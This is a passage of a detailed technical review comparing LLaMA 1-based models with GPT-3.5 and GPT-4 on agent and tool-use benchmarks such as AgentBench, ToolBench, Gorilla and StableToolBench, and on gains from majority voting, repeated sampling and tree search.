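In the household environment, three of the five derivatives each completed 3 of the 50 tasks. Guanaco-65B completed 6, GPT-3.5 completed 8 and GPT-4 completed 39. The household results therefore mainly show GPT-4's lead over all the other models, including GPT-3.5.

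Three of the models in the table share a 33B base, so their scores can be used to compare their tuning data. Guanaco-33B scored 0.39, WizardLM-30B 0.46 and Vicuna-33B 0.73. Vicuna was trained on conversations with many turns, whereas WizardLM was trained on single instructions, so conversational data may have helped. But almost half of Vicuna's lead over Guanaco-33B comes from the card game task, which had only 20 games in the first version of the test.

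Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also conclude in the conference edition of *AgentBench*, which covers 29 models, that training on high-quality multi-turn conversations could improve agents. The 2023 paper's main evidence for the value of such data comes from Llama 2. Vicuna-13B v1.5, tuned on ShareGPT conversations, scored 0.93, compared with 0.77 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 13B. This evidence is fragile too, because Meta's model would be ahead without the puzzles, on which Vicuna scored 8.0 and Meta's model scored zero.

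Code Llama 34B, another Llama 2 derivative, has the highest score of any open model, 0.96. The paper lists WizardLM-13B as version 1.0 in the table of tested models but as version 1.2, which is based on Llama 2, in the table of results. Since it is unclear which version was tested, its score of 0.66 is best left out of the LLaMA 1 comparison.

### Two versions of the scores

The first version of the paper has different scores from the later ones, and people quote both.

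| Model | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.41 | 4.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.55 | 2.32 |
| WizardLM-30B v1.0 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.62 (v1.1, LLaMA 1) | 0.93 (v1.5, Llama 2) |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.59 (v1.0, LLaMA 1) | 0.66 (v1.2, Llama 2) |
| Koala-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.24 (v1.1, LLaMA 1) | 0.56 (v1.5, Llama 2) |

Vicuna-7B's second score is more than double its first, but the two results come from models with different bases. WizardLM-30B's score fell by almost half although the model didn't change, partly because of the scoring rule. It scored 12.7 on the database tasks both times, but the average rose from 8 to 13, so the same result added much less to its overall score. If the averages had stayed the same, it would have scored about 0.56 instead of 0.46.

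The rest of the drop came from lower scores in individual environments, especially the card game. In the first version, WizardLM-30B scored 10.0 on the card game by winning two of 20 games, and those two wins contributed 0.14 of its overall score of 0.83. In the later versions, it scored 0.3 on the card game. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between open models therefore mean very little, but the gap to GPT-3.5 is large in both the first and later versions.

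### How the runs failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. A run failed for invalid format if the model's response wasn't in the required form, and for invalid action if the form was right but the environment didn't allow the action. A run could also reach its task limit, usually because the model used up all its turns or repeated itself, or exceed the model's context limit.

| Outcome | Closed models | Open models |
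|---|---|---|
| Completed | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Invalid action | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Task limit reached | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| Context limit exceeded | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The open models include Llama 2 derivatives and unrelated models, so these shares are only a rough guide to LLaMA 1. A completed run can also have a wrong answer. Across all models, 75.0% of operating-system runs were completed, but the average success rate was 10.8%. Most failures on the operating-system tasks were wrong answers.

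In a few environments, models often failed by breaking the rules of the interface. Invalid formats ended 53.3% of database runs and 38.5% of card games. A single badly formatted response ends a database run, and even GPT-4 sometimes left out the required "Action" label. In the household environment, 64.1% of runs ended with an invalid action. These failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, which tuning can improve without improving its planning.

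The first version of the paper describes another failure of this kind. After several turns, some models stopped acting as agents and replied with an apology and an explanation that a language model can't control an operating system.

Running out of turns was the most common failure overall, ending 67.9% of knowledge-graph runs and 82.5% of puzzles. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak reasoning and decision-making. In their best example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had to put a clean bar of soap on a bathroom counter.

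GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet without finding any soap, and tried to report that the task had failed. The environment replied that nothing had happened. GPT-4 then checked the counter, found the soap there, washed it in the sink and put it back. GPT-3.5 started with a sensible plan. It opened the first cabinet, found a cloth and closed the cabinet again. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking over to it, so the environment described the first cabinet again. GPT-3.5 apologised, reopened the first cabinet and repeated these steps until the run ended, without identifying the problem.

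### Was the test fair to LLaMA 1?

The most serious objection is that a conversation could grow far too long for a LLaMA 1 model before AgentBench trimmed it. LLaMA 1 can hold 2,048 tokens, but AgentBench dropped the oldest messages only when the conversation reached about 3,500. It always kept the first message, which contains the instructions, and added a note giving the number of messages left out.

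The 3,500-token limit is also approximate, because every model splits text differently. Liu and colleagues counted one token for every six letters of a word, rounded up. The product code B000VOHH8I counts as two tokens under that rule, but LLaMA uses four for its digits alone. Shell output, product lists and tables are full of such text, so the real excess was probably larger.

The effect of an overlong input depends on how the software running the model handles it. Cutting the beginning removes the rules and the list of allowed actions, while cutting the end removes the result of the model's last action. Only OpenAI's older text-davinci models ever produced a context-limit error, so the absence of such errors among open models doesn't show that their inputs fit. The first version of the AgentBench paper says that a context of 2,000 tokens hurt some open models.

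LLaMA 1's context window was probably most limiting on the knowledge graph task. The task's instructions and worked example come to about 700 words, with many long labels such as "spaceflight.rocket_engine_cycle.rocket_engines". They would fill roughly half of the window before the question.

Still, the short window can't explain most of the gap. Llama 2's window is twice as long, enough for about 3,500 tokens, yet its chat models scored only 0.34 at 7B, 0.77 at 13B and 0.78 at 70B. Vicuna-33B also did badly on database tasks, which take only about five turns. It scored 11.0 on them, against GPT-3.5's 36.7.

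Liu and colleagues gave chat models the history as a normal conversation, which weakens a second possible objection, that an unfamiliar prompt format put the open models at a disadvantage. They used plain "USER" and "AGENT" labels only for models that can only continue a text, such as text-davinci-003. However, all models had the same instructions, usually with one worked example, and generated their most likely response with no second attempts. A developer building a product on Vicuna could have adapted the prompt to the model and would probably have got better results.

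The test set-up certainly affected some scores. Llama 2 13B chat rose from 3.1 to 25.3 on the web shopping task between the two versions of the paper, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by about three points. A single low score for an open model may therefore be due as much to a poor match with the test software as to a lack of ability.

OpenAI's models also helped make the test. GPT-4 wrote many of the operating-system problems, and GPT-3.5 reworded database tasks and hosted the puzzles. This could have given OpenAI's models a small advantage, but probably not a decisive one, since two of Anthropic's Claude models scored 2.49 and 2.44, slightly above GPT-3.5.

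### AgentBench in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use parts of AgentBench, often to train agents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, trained open models in five of its environments with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards. The trained models outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on these five tasks. They had the advantage of practising in the same environments, but the result also suggests that a 2023 derivative might have missed a lot by training only on other models' text.

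Zhang and colleagues also replaced the custom text formats of 2023 with function calls, a standard structured way for a model to request an action. This makes the newer results hard to compare with Vicuna's, because formatting mistakes ended many of the original runs. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of agent safety, uses 109 household tasks from the function-call version to check general ability.

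*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses six of AgentBench's environments to study whether agents trained on recorded runs learn the meaning of a task or just the details of its interface. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) tests agents on the original ALFWorld and WebShop, two benchmarks that AgentBench adapted, and allows up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

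## Training LLaMA 1 to use software tools

The LLaMA 1 derivatives in AgentBench had been trained mostly on conversations and general instructions. Other researchers trained LLaMA 1 specifically to use software tools, and some of the resulting models scored close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, although the closest results came from narrow tasks or lenient scoring. Two unrelated benchmarks in this area are both named ToolBench. SambaNova, an AI hardware company, released one covering eight tools in May 2023. A team led from Tsinghua University released the other in July, covering more than 16,000 web services.

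### How an API call goes wrong

A program makes its functions available to other programs through an application programming interface, or API. To use one, a model writes an API call, which names a function and supplies its arguments (the values the function needs). Software runs the call and returns the result.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, introduced the SambaNova benchmark and sorted the failures they saw into three kinds. In their example, the model has to move a robot to position (20, 30):

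```python
robot.move_to(20, 30)   # correct
robot.raise_arm(20)     # wrong function
robot.move_to(30, 20)   # wrong arguments
```

A model can also write text that won't run, for instance by putting the correct call inside an English explanation. A person would understand the answer, but the software tries to execute the explanation too.

On 100 requests for weather data, with the API's documentation in the prompt but no solved examples, LLaMA 30B failed 61 times. It chose the wrong function in 22 cases, gave wrong arguments in 32 and wrote something that wouldn't run in 7. GPT-4 failed 19 times and never chose the wrong function. It usually chose the right function even without the documentation, which led Xu and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI's training data had included examples of such calls. If they were right, part of GPT-4's lead on this tool came from having seen similar calls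 in training.

### A day of work per tool

The gap was much wider on home search, a simulated service for finding houses. The model had to make several calls in order: set the location, choose between buying and renting, set criteria such as the number of bedrooms, and submit the search. With only the documentation, GPT-4 succeeded on 76.6% of the requests and LLaMA 30B on none.

Xu and colleagues then gave LLaMA three kinds of help:

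- **Training on templated examples.** A developer writes a request with blanks for the city, the number of bedrooms and so on, along with the matching calls. A script fills the blanks with random values. For home search, 100 templates produced 1,800 training examples.
- **Retrieved demonstrations.** A search program finds the three solved requests most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt.
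- **A system prompt.** Fixed instructions at the start of the prompt tell the model to write only code.

Preparing the templates and demonstrations took a developer about one day per tool. GPT-4 got the demonstrations and the system prompt but no training, because OpenAI didn't yet let customers fine-tune it.

The table shows success rates on six of the eight tools. Tabletop is a simulated robot arm that moves blocks and bowls.

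| Tool | LLaMA 30B, documentation only | LLaMA 30B, demonstrations | LLaMA 30B, all three aids | GPT-3.5, demonstrations | GPT-4, demonstrations and system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 39.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Cat pictures | 49.0 | 84.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Home search | 0.0 | 66.0 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Trip booking | 0.0 | 45.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 99.2 |
| Google Sheets | 0.0 | 37.1 | 2.9 | 51.4 | 68.6 |
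| Tabletop | – | 34.3 | 7.5 | 33.3 | 83.8 |

On home search, the three aids together raised LLaMA's score from 0 to 87.0, which closed 89% of the gap to GPT-4's 98.0. LLaMA also passed GPT-3.5, which had no system prompt or training. The test requests needed combinations of functions that never appeared together in the training examples, so LLaMA had not simply memorised the answers. Demonstrations alone raised the score to 66.0 and training alone raised it to 85.0, so either would have produced most of the improvement.

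Training lowered LLaMA's score on Google Sheets. The untrained model completed 26 of the 70 tasks when given demonstrations, while the trained model completed 2 with every aid. The system prompt doesn't explain the drop, because LLaMA scored 11.4% with the system prompt alone and 5.7% with training added. The same training method also lowered the Google Sheets scores of StarCoder and CodeGen, which are both specialised in code.

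The training mix probably explains much of this. Xu and colleagues trained one model on all eight tools at once, and Google Sheets supplied only 118 of about 9,700 examples. The tasks also require more than filling in a known pattern. One shows a small table of products, costs and prices and asks for beef's price to become 10. The correct call is

```python
worksheet.update("C2", 10)
```

The model has to work out that it needs cell C2 by finding beef in the second row and the price in the third column, because the request doesn't mention the cell. Practice at copying a city's name into a weather request helps little with this.

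Xu and colleagues report that open models became competitive with GPT-4 on four of the eight tools, but this result is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 and the trained LLaMA both scored zero on WebShop, which AgentBench also uses. In a household simulator, neither model's programs were much like the reference solutions. The other two tools, the weather and cat-picture services, need just one call per request.

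Ordinary instruction tuning didn't improve tool use in tests by Xu and colleagues. They compared LLaMA 13B with a version tuned on Alpaca-style instructions and GPT-4's responses, giving both models three demonstrations. The tuned model did worse on six of the eight tools. Scores fell from 74.0 to 43.0 on cat pictures and from 17.1 to 9.5 on Tabletop, but rose from 35.8 to 40.8 on trip booking. Four other pairs of base and tuned models showed no significant improvement either. These tests require exact calls, and a model's habit of writing helpful explanations can interfere with producing them.

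### Gorilla and a catalogue of machine-learning models

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B for the narrower job of writing the line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model from an online library. For example, a user might ask for a way to turn recorded speech into text. Their benchmark, APIBench, contains 1,645 calls from three libraries. GPT-4 wrote about ten requests for each call and was told not to name the API.

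Software scores each answer without running its code. It converts the code into a syntax tree, a diagram of the function and its arguments, and looks for a match among the calls in the dataset. If the right answer loads a model called densenet121 from a particular collection, the model and collection names have to match, but optional settings don't.

The table gives the percentage of correct calls from each model, first with only the user's request and then with the correct piece of documentation added.

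| Model | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub | Torch Hub, with document | Hugging Face, with document | TensorFlow Hub, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Gorilla 7B | 59.1 | 71.7 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 41.8 | 66.3 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 66.1 | 85.1 | 55.9 |

Without documentation, Gorilla beat GPT-4 by 20 to 66 points. Its lead on Hugging Face may be understated, because Patil and colleagues held Gorilla to a stricter standard there. They checked only whether the other models chose the right category.

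Still, Gorilla had a large advantage over GPT-4 because it had been trained to write many of the exact names needed in the test. Patil and colleagues split their data by request, so the test requests were new, but the APIs behind them could also appear in training. GPT-4 had to produce these names without that fine-tuning, and on TensorFlow Hub, 79% of its calls referred to something that didn't exist.

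When the prompt contained the right document, GPT-3.5 was within two points of Gorilla on all three libraries. With an ordinary keyword search, which often returned the wrong document, Gorilla scored 40.3, 17.0 and 41.9, and GPT-3.5 scored 38.2, 17.3 and 54.2. Gorilla's clear win over the closed models therefore came mostly from having learned the catalogue. That is useful to someone who works with those libraries, but it is weak evidence of a model's ability to use an unfamiliar tool or to make several calls in a row.

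### How ToolLLaMA learned from ChatGPT

Tsinghua ToolBench tests both of those abilities. *ToolLLM* started with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept the 16,464 that worked and gave useful responses. These cover 49 categories, including sports, finance and weather.

ChatGPT did nearly all the remaining work. Given a few APIs and their documentation, it invented requests that would need them. The prompt included an example in which a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, and asks for cat facts, NBA news and a hotel in Houston for the party. ChatGPT then tried to fulfil each request by calling the real services, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. In July 2023, they trained LLaMA 1 7B on 12,657 of these solution paths to make the first version of ToolLLaMA. Like Vicuna, it is an imitation model, but its training data includes ChatGPT's API calls as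 well as its written replies.

API responses can be very long, so the researchers removed unimportant fields from any response over 2,048 tokens and cut off whatever still exceeded that limit. A single response could still fill LLaMA 1's entire original context.

### One path or many

In 2023, such agents usually used ReAct, a loop of thought, action and observation that AgentBench also used. ReAct follows a single path, so every mistake stays in the conversation, and the model may keep repeating it, as GPT-3.5 did when it searched the cabinets for soap.

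The *ToolLLM* researchers replaced the single path with a tree, which they explored by depth-first search:

1. The model writes a thought and a call, the software runs the call, and the response becomes part of the path.
2. The model continues along this path for as long as it seems promising.
3. If a call fails or the path looks hopeless, the model gives up on it, returns to an earlier point and tries a different action.
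4. The search ends when the model gives a final answer or exhausts its budget.

A textbook version of the search would generate several possible actions at every step and have the model rank them. Ranking n actions takes roughly n log n comparisons, and each comparison is another request to the model. The researchers noticed that the action the model wrote first usually ranked highest, so they skipped the ranking and generated alternatives only after a failure. When nothing fails, the search is identical to ReAct and needs no extra requests.

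Depth-first search might do better than a single ReAct run partly because it uses more computation, so the researchers also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had used as much. With ChatGPT as the model, a single ReAct run completed 35.3% of requests, repeated runs completed 44.5% and depth-first search completed 63.8%, so backtracking helped more than starting again.

### Two versions of ToolLLaMA

The table shows the average pass rates in the July and October versions of the paper.

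| Model | ReAct | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| *July 2023* | | |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | – | 0 |
| ToolLLaMA (LLaMA 1 7B) | 15.0 | 61.0 |
| ChatGPT | 44.0 | 69.6 |
| *October 2023* | | |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0 | 0 |
| ToolLLaMA (Llama 2 7B) | 29.0 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |

If an untuned LLaMA 1 7B would also have scored zero, training closed 88% of the gap to ChatGPT with search (61.0 / 69.6) but only 34% with ReAct (15.0 / 44.0). Using search instead of ReAct raised ToolLLaMA's score by 46.0 points and ChatGPT's by 25.6, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and so benefits more from being able to backtrack.

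Vicuna and Alpaca did not pass a single request, despite extensive work on the prompts. This was probably due to the required format as well as the models' ability, since every step had to contain a thought, the name of an API and its parameters. In AgentBench, by contrast, the larger Vicuna-33B solved some tasks of every kind.

The better-known claim that ToolLLaMA matched ChatGPT comes from the October version, for which the researchers had switched from LLaMA 1 to Llama 2 7B. They had also used about ten times as much training data and extended the model's context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The difference between the two ToolLLaMA scores doesn't measure the effect of these changes, because ChatGPT's score with search dropped by almost 5 points between the two versions.

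The project's Hugging Face page, ToolBench, also offers a third model, "ToolLLaMA-7b-v1", which is the older base model, LLaMA 7B, tuned on the newer examples, labeled "new version data". Neither set of published scores clearly belongs to this model.

### Did ToolLLaMA really come close to ChatGPT?

The July pass rate measured how often a model finished a request within a limited budget. This rewarded declaring an answer, even a bad one. Search gives a model more chances to declare an answer, which may explain part of ToolLLaMA's rise from 15.0 to 61.0.

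For the second measure, the win rate, ChatGPT compared two attempts at the same request. Its instructions favoured an attempt with a final answer over one without. If both attempts failed, it was told to prefer more successful calls and a greater variety of tools, so a model could win without completing the request. ChatGPT had also written the requests and the training solutions, and it was one of the models being tested.

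By October, the pass rate had a different flaw. A judge first decided whether the available APIs could fulfil the request at all, and a request it considered unsolvable counted as a pass. Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, write the rule as

pass rate = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved).

The pass rate counts requests that the judge labels non-solvable as passes. If the judge labels 60 of 100 requests non-solvable and the model solves 10 of the other 40, the pass rate is 70%, though only 10 users got what they asked for. When Du and colleagues gave the model randomly chosen APIs, which were almost always useless for the request, the pass rate was 99.0%.

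That experiment is an extreme case, since the main ToolLLaMA results used APIs that suited each request, but the flaw mattered there too. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 requests three times along a single path and three times with search. The judge labelled 23 to 40 requests unsolvable after the single-path runs and 54 to 68 after the search runs. It counted 16 to 20 answers as solved without search and 17 to 22 with it. Search raised the pass rate from about 34% to 51%, nearly all of it because the judge labelled more requests unsolvable.

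Human annotators then checked samples of the judges' decisions. The GPT-3.5 judge was right 68% of the time about whether an answer solved the request, and 56% of the time about which of two attempts was better, only slightly above chance. The GPT-4 judge was right 74% and 78% of the time, respectively. Each sample had only 50 questions, so the percentages are rough.

The services themselves also changed. When Guo and colleagues retested the APIs, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of all calls failed because of errors in the benchmark's own copy of the documentation, rather than because an API had disappeared. A model tested in 2024 faced a different environment from one tested in 2023.

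Guo and colleagues repeated the October experiment with the Llama 2 version of ToolLLaMA on one of the six groups of test requests. ToolLLaMA's pass rate with search fell from the published 57.0% to 34.0%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%, leaving ToolLLaMA 19 points behind. Perhaps ToolLLaMA was worse at working around broken services because it had trained only on successful attempts.

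StableToolBench tries to remove these problems. It stores and replays responses to earlier calls, and if a service no longer works, GPT-4 generates a plausible response from the documentation. It tests every model on the same 765 requests, which three language models had selected as solvable from the original 1,100, and GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Model | Single path | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
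| ToolLLaMA (Llama 2 7B) | 33.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.2 | 58.5 |

Search still helped every model, so its benefit was real, although the older scoring had distorted it. Even with search, ToolLLaMA only matched GPT-3.5 without search. The ranking of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 means little, because GPT-4 was slightly ahead in an earlier run with a different version of the judge. ToolLLaMA trailed GPT-3.5 by 16 points, which is much more than that kind of variation.

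Du and colleagues got lower scores with a stricter test. They reviewed the requests by hand, kept only those that some API in the collection could fulfil, and counted only solved requests as passes. ToolLLaMA with search scored 25.6% when it was given the reference APIs. With the APIs that ToolLLM's search program found, ToolLLaMA scored 22.9% and GPT-4 scored 31.8%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, avoided the problem of broken services by not calling any. They gave each model a recorded history of earlier steps and compared its next step with the one in a successful ChatGPT run. On requests involving tools from the training data, ToolLLaMA chose the same function as the recording 47.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% for ChatGPT and 55.5% for GPT-4. For tools outside that data, the figures were 45.1%, 54.7% and 55.3%. This method favours ChatGPT,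 which produced the recordings, and a different choice isn't necessarily wrong.

In this test, ToolLLaMA called nonexistent functions in 4.0% of steps on familiar tools, compared with 7.4% for ChatGPT. This low rate depended on a long context. When Shen and colleagues reduced the input limit from 8,192 tokens to 4,096, the rate rose to 33.9% and the share of matching choices fell to 19.5%. The shorter limit is still twice LLaMA 1's original context length.

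Guo and colleagues tested the Llama 2 version of ToolLLaMA, and the other two groups don't say which version they tested. The July model had a weaker base and about a tenth as much training data as the Llama 2 version. It trailed ChatGPT by 8.6 points even under a scoring rule that rewarded declaring an answer. The true gap was probably at least 16 points, which was the gap between its successor and GPT-3.5 in StableToolBench.

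## What repeated sampling and search added

Single-answer scores understate what LLaMA 1 could do. The untuned 65B model scored 50.9% on GSM8K with one answer per problem, but 69.7% when Touvron and colleagues had it answer each problem 100 times and kept the most common answer. The best fine-tuned 65B model scored only 59.7% with one answer. However, much of this extra ability was hard to use, and GPT-3.5 also improved with more tries.

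### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method. The model solves the same problem many times, with enough randomness that its chains of thought differ, and a program picks the most common final answer.

Majority voting works when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model correctly finds that Mrs. Lim earned $616 in 35 of 100 attempts. In another 20 it omits the leftover milk and answers $700, and in the other 45 it makes assorted mistakes. The vote gives $616, so the model gets full credit for the problem despite being right only about a third of the time. If it had answered $700 in 40 attempts, the vote would be wrong, and drawing more samples wouldn't help.

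The table compares voting by the untuned models with the best single-answer scores after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| LLaMA 1 size | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, 100 votes | GSM8K, best fine-tuned, one answer | MATH, one answer | MATH, 256 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.0 | 18.1 | 49.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 13B | 17.8 | 29.3 | 52.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 33B | 35.6 | 53.1 | 57.9 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| 65B | 50.9 | 69.7 | 59.7 | 10.6 | 20.5 |

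Fine-tuning helped the 7B model far more than voting did, but voting helped the 65B model more. This suggests that the largest model could already solve many problems that its first answer got wrong. It still failed most competition problems. With 256 votes on MATH, the 65B model scored almost 14 points below the 34.1 that GPT-3.5 scored with one answer.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few votes. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) reports a score of 68.0 on GSM8K for the same 65B model with 20 votes. Going from one answer to 20 therefore took about 110 extra answers for each additional problem solved. Going from 20 to 100 took more than 4,000, but this figure is rough because the scores come from different experiments.

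### What 100 programs contained

On HumanEval, the 65B model scored 23.7 at pass@1 and 79.3 at pass@100. Touvron and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the first score and 0.8, which makes sampling more random, for the second.

If every problem had a 23.7% chance of being solved by each program, the chance that 100 independent programs would all fail on a given problem would be

(1 − 0.237)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000000002.

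The model would then have solved all 164 problems, but it missed about 34 (20.7%). The higher temperature may have lowered each program's success rate, but that can't explain the misses. Even at a 10% success rate, the chance of all 100 programs failing would be about 1 in 38,000.

The model's success rate must therefore have varied widely between problems, with some solved often and others almost never. A problem with a 3% success rate has only a 5% chance of going unsolved after 100 programs, so most of the 34 must have had lower rates.

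The smaller models left more problems unsolved. Their pass@100 scores were 70.7 at 33B, 52.5 at 13B and 36.5 at 7B.

### Producing a right answer and recognising it

Even when one of the 100 programs works, the user still has to find it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) calls the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage" and the ability to pick out the correct samples "precision".

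"Large Language Monkeys" tested repeated sampling on 128 MATH problems with Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released in 2024. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The paper also tested three ways to select an answer: voting, scoring by a second model trained for that purpose, and a combination of the two. Voting misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, and the largest improvement from any of the three methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

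Coverage in math can also include lucky guesses. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000, but it probably didn't reason its way to most of those answers. Guessing seems to matter less for stronger models on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found that over 90% used valid reasoning.

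Tests can pick out a correct program from many samples, but HumanEval's pass@100 relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer asking for a new function may not have any. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tried selecting programs without those tests. The model wrote its own test inputs, and a program ran 100 candidate solutions on them and chose the most common set of outputs. CodeGen-16B, an open model specialised in code, scored 34.1 on HumanEval this way. Liu and colleagues, who built EvalPlus, measured the same model at 32.2 with one program and 81.5 at pass@100, so voting on outputs captured almost none of the potential gain. LLaMA 65B's pass@100 score of 79.3 is likewise an upper limit that a user could reach only with tests as good as the benchmark's.

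Weak tests inflate scores more as the number of samples grows, because wrong programs have more chances to pass. The stricter tests in HumanEval+ lowered Vicuna-13B's score by about 2 points at pass@1 and 9 at pass@100.

Agents add a further problem because their actions can change the system they work on. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, Brown and colleagues raised the share of software issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, where each attempt was a complete run of many turns. Repeated sampling suits software projects because every run can start from a fresh copy and the project's tests can check the result. An agent working on a live system often has only one try, because if it deletes the wrong file or pays the wrong person, the next attempt doesn't start from the same place.

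### Giving both sides the same number of samples

LLaMA 65B's 69.7 comes from a vote over 100 answers, while OpenAI's published 57.1 for GPT-3.5 comes from a single answer, so the two scores don't show that the open model is better at grade-school math. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports a 17.9-point gain from voting on GSM8K in its tests of large closed models, close to the 18.8 points that LLaMA 65B gained.

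Two studies drew equal numbers of samples from Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5. The code scores below come from Liu and colleagues and the math scores from Aggarwal and colleagues, all rounded to whole points.

| Test | Samples per problem | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, any program passes | 1 | 15 | 69 |
| HumanEval, any program passes | 10 | 30 | 89 |
| HumanEval, any program passes | 100 | 55 | 94 |
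| HumanEval+, any program passes | 100 | 46 | 90 |
| GSM8K, majority vote | 40 | 32 | 83 |

GPT-3.5 was more likely to write a correct program in one attempt than Vicuna was in 100. The gap in percentage points was smaller at 100 samples than at one, largely because GPT-3.5 had little room left to improve. With 100 samples, GPT-3.5 left about 10 of the 164 problems unsolved, and Vicuna left about 74.

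Vicuna's 55 is also close to the 52.5 that Meta reported for the untuned 13B model, so tuning on conversations seems to have added little coding ability, even counting correct answers that the model rarely gives.

The GSM8K gap of 51 points is no smaller than one would expect from single answers. Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how many samples each model needed before its vote settled. Their rule stops sampling when the leading answer is at least 95% likely to stay ahead of the runner-up. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the probability is the share of the curve

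p^(v₂) · (1 − p)^(v₁)

that lies between p = 0 and p = 0.5, where p stands for the runner-up's unknown share of the votes between the two. Three identical answers in a row give 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.8%, so sampling continues. A fourth gives 96.9%, and it stops. GPT-3.5 needed 9.2 samples per GSM8K problem on average and Vicuna needed 26.8, because Vicuna's answers agreed less often. Vicuna thus used almost three times as many samples to reach a far lower score.

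Several attempts by a weaker model can be cheaper than one attempt by a stronger model and solve more problems. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by DeepSeek's model at each of 300 software issues with one attempt by each of two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the prices of the time, DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. Each resolved issue cost about $0.12 with DeepSeek's model, $0.54 with GPT-4o and $0.64 with Claude. The comparison assumes that tests can identify the successful attempt. The approach also requires a model that succeeds reasonably often, which LLaMA 1 derivatives didn't on tasks like these.

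### Better ways to use the extra computation

Plain sampling treats every attempt separately. Two research teams tried more elaborate methods on untuned LLaMA 1 models.

O'Brien and Lewis used contrastive decoding, which compares the 65B model with a much weaker one of 1.5 billion parameters while it writes. At each step, the method discards tokens that the large model considers less than a tenth as likely as its favourite. It then scores the others as

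score = (1 + β) · (large model's score) − β · (small model's score),

with β usually set to 0.5. Suppose the large model gives a 50% probability to copying a number from the question and 40% to starting the next step, while the small model gives 60% and 10%. The formula favours the next step, because that is where the large model's judgement differs most from the small one's.

This raised the 65B model's GSM8K score from 51.0 to 56.8 with one answer and from 68.0 to 74.0 with 20 votes, and added only about 3% to the computation. It didn't help on MATH (10.6 to 10.3). In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the model misunderstood fewer questions and skipped fewer steps but made more arithmetic errors, though each difference was only a few problems. The score of 74.0 is just below the 76.0 that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 with one answer, and 9 points below GPT-3.5's score with 40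 votes.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, had LLaMA 33B search through possible plans. Their method, RAP, uses the model both to propose actions and to predict what each action would do. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the most promising branch of the tree of plans so far, with a bonus for branches that the search has rarely visited.
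2. At the end of that branch, have the model propose several actions and predict the state after each one.
3. Continue from one of these states until the plan ends.
4. Use the rewards along the path to update the estimated value of every action on it.

They tested it on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of moves needed.

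| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B, one plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA 33B, any of 10 plans | 23 | 7 | 0 |
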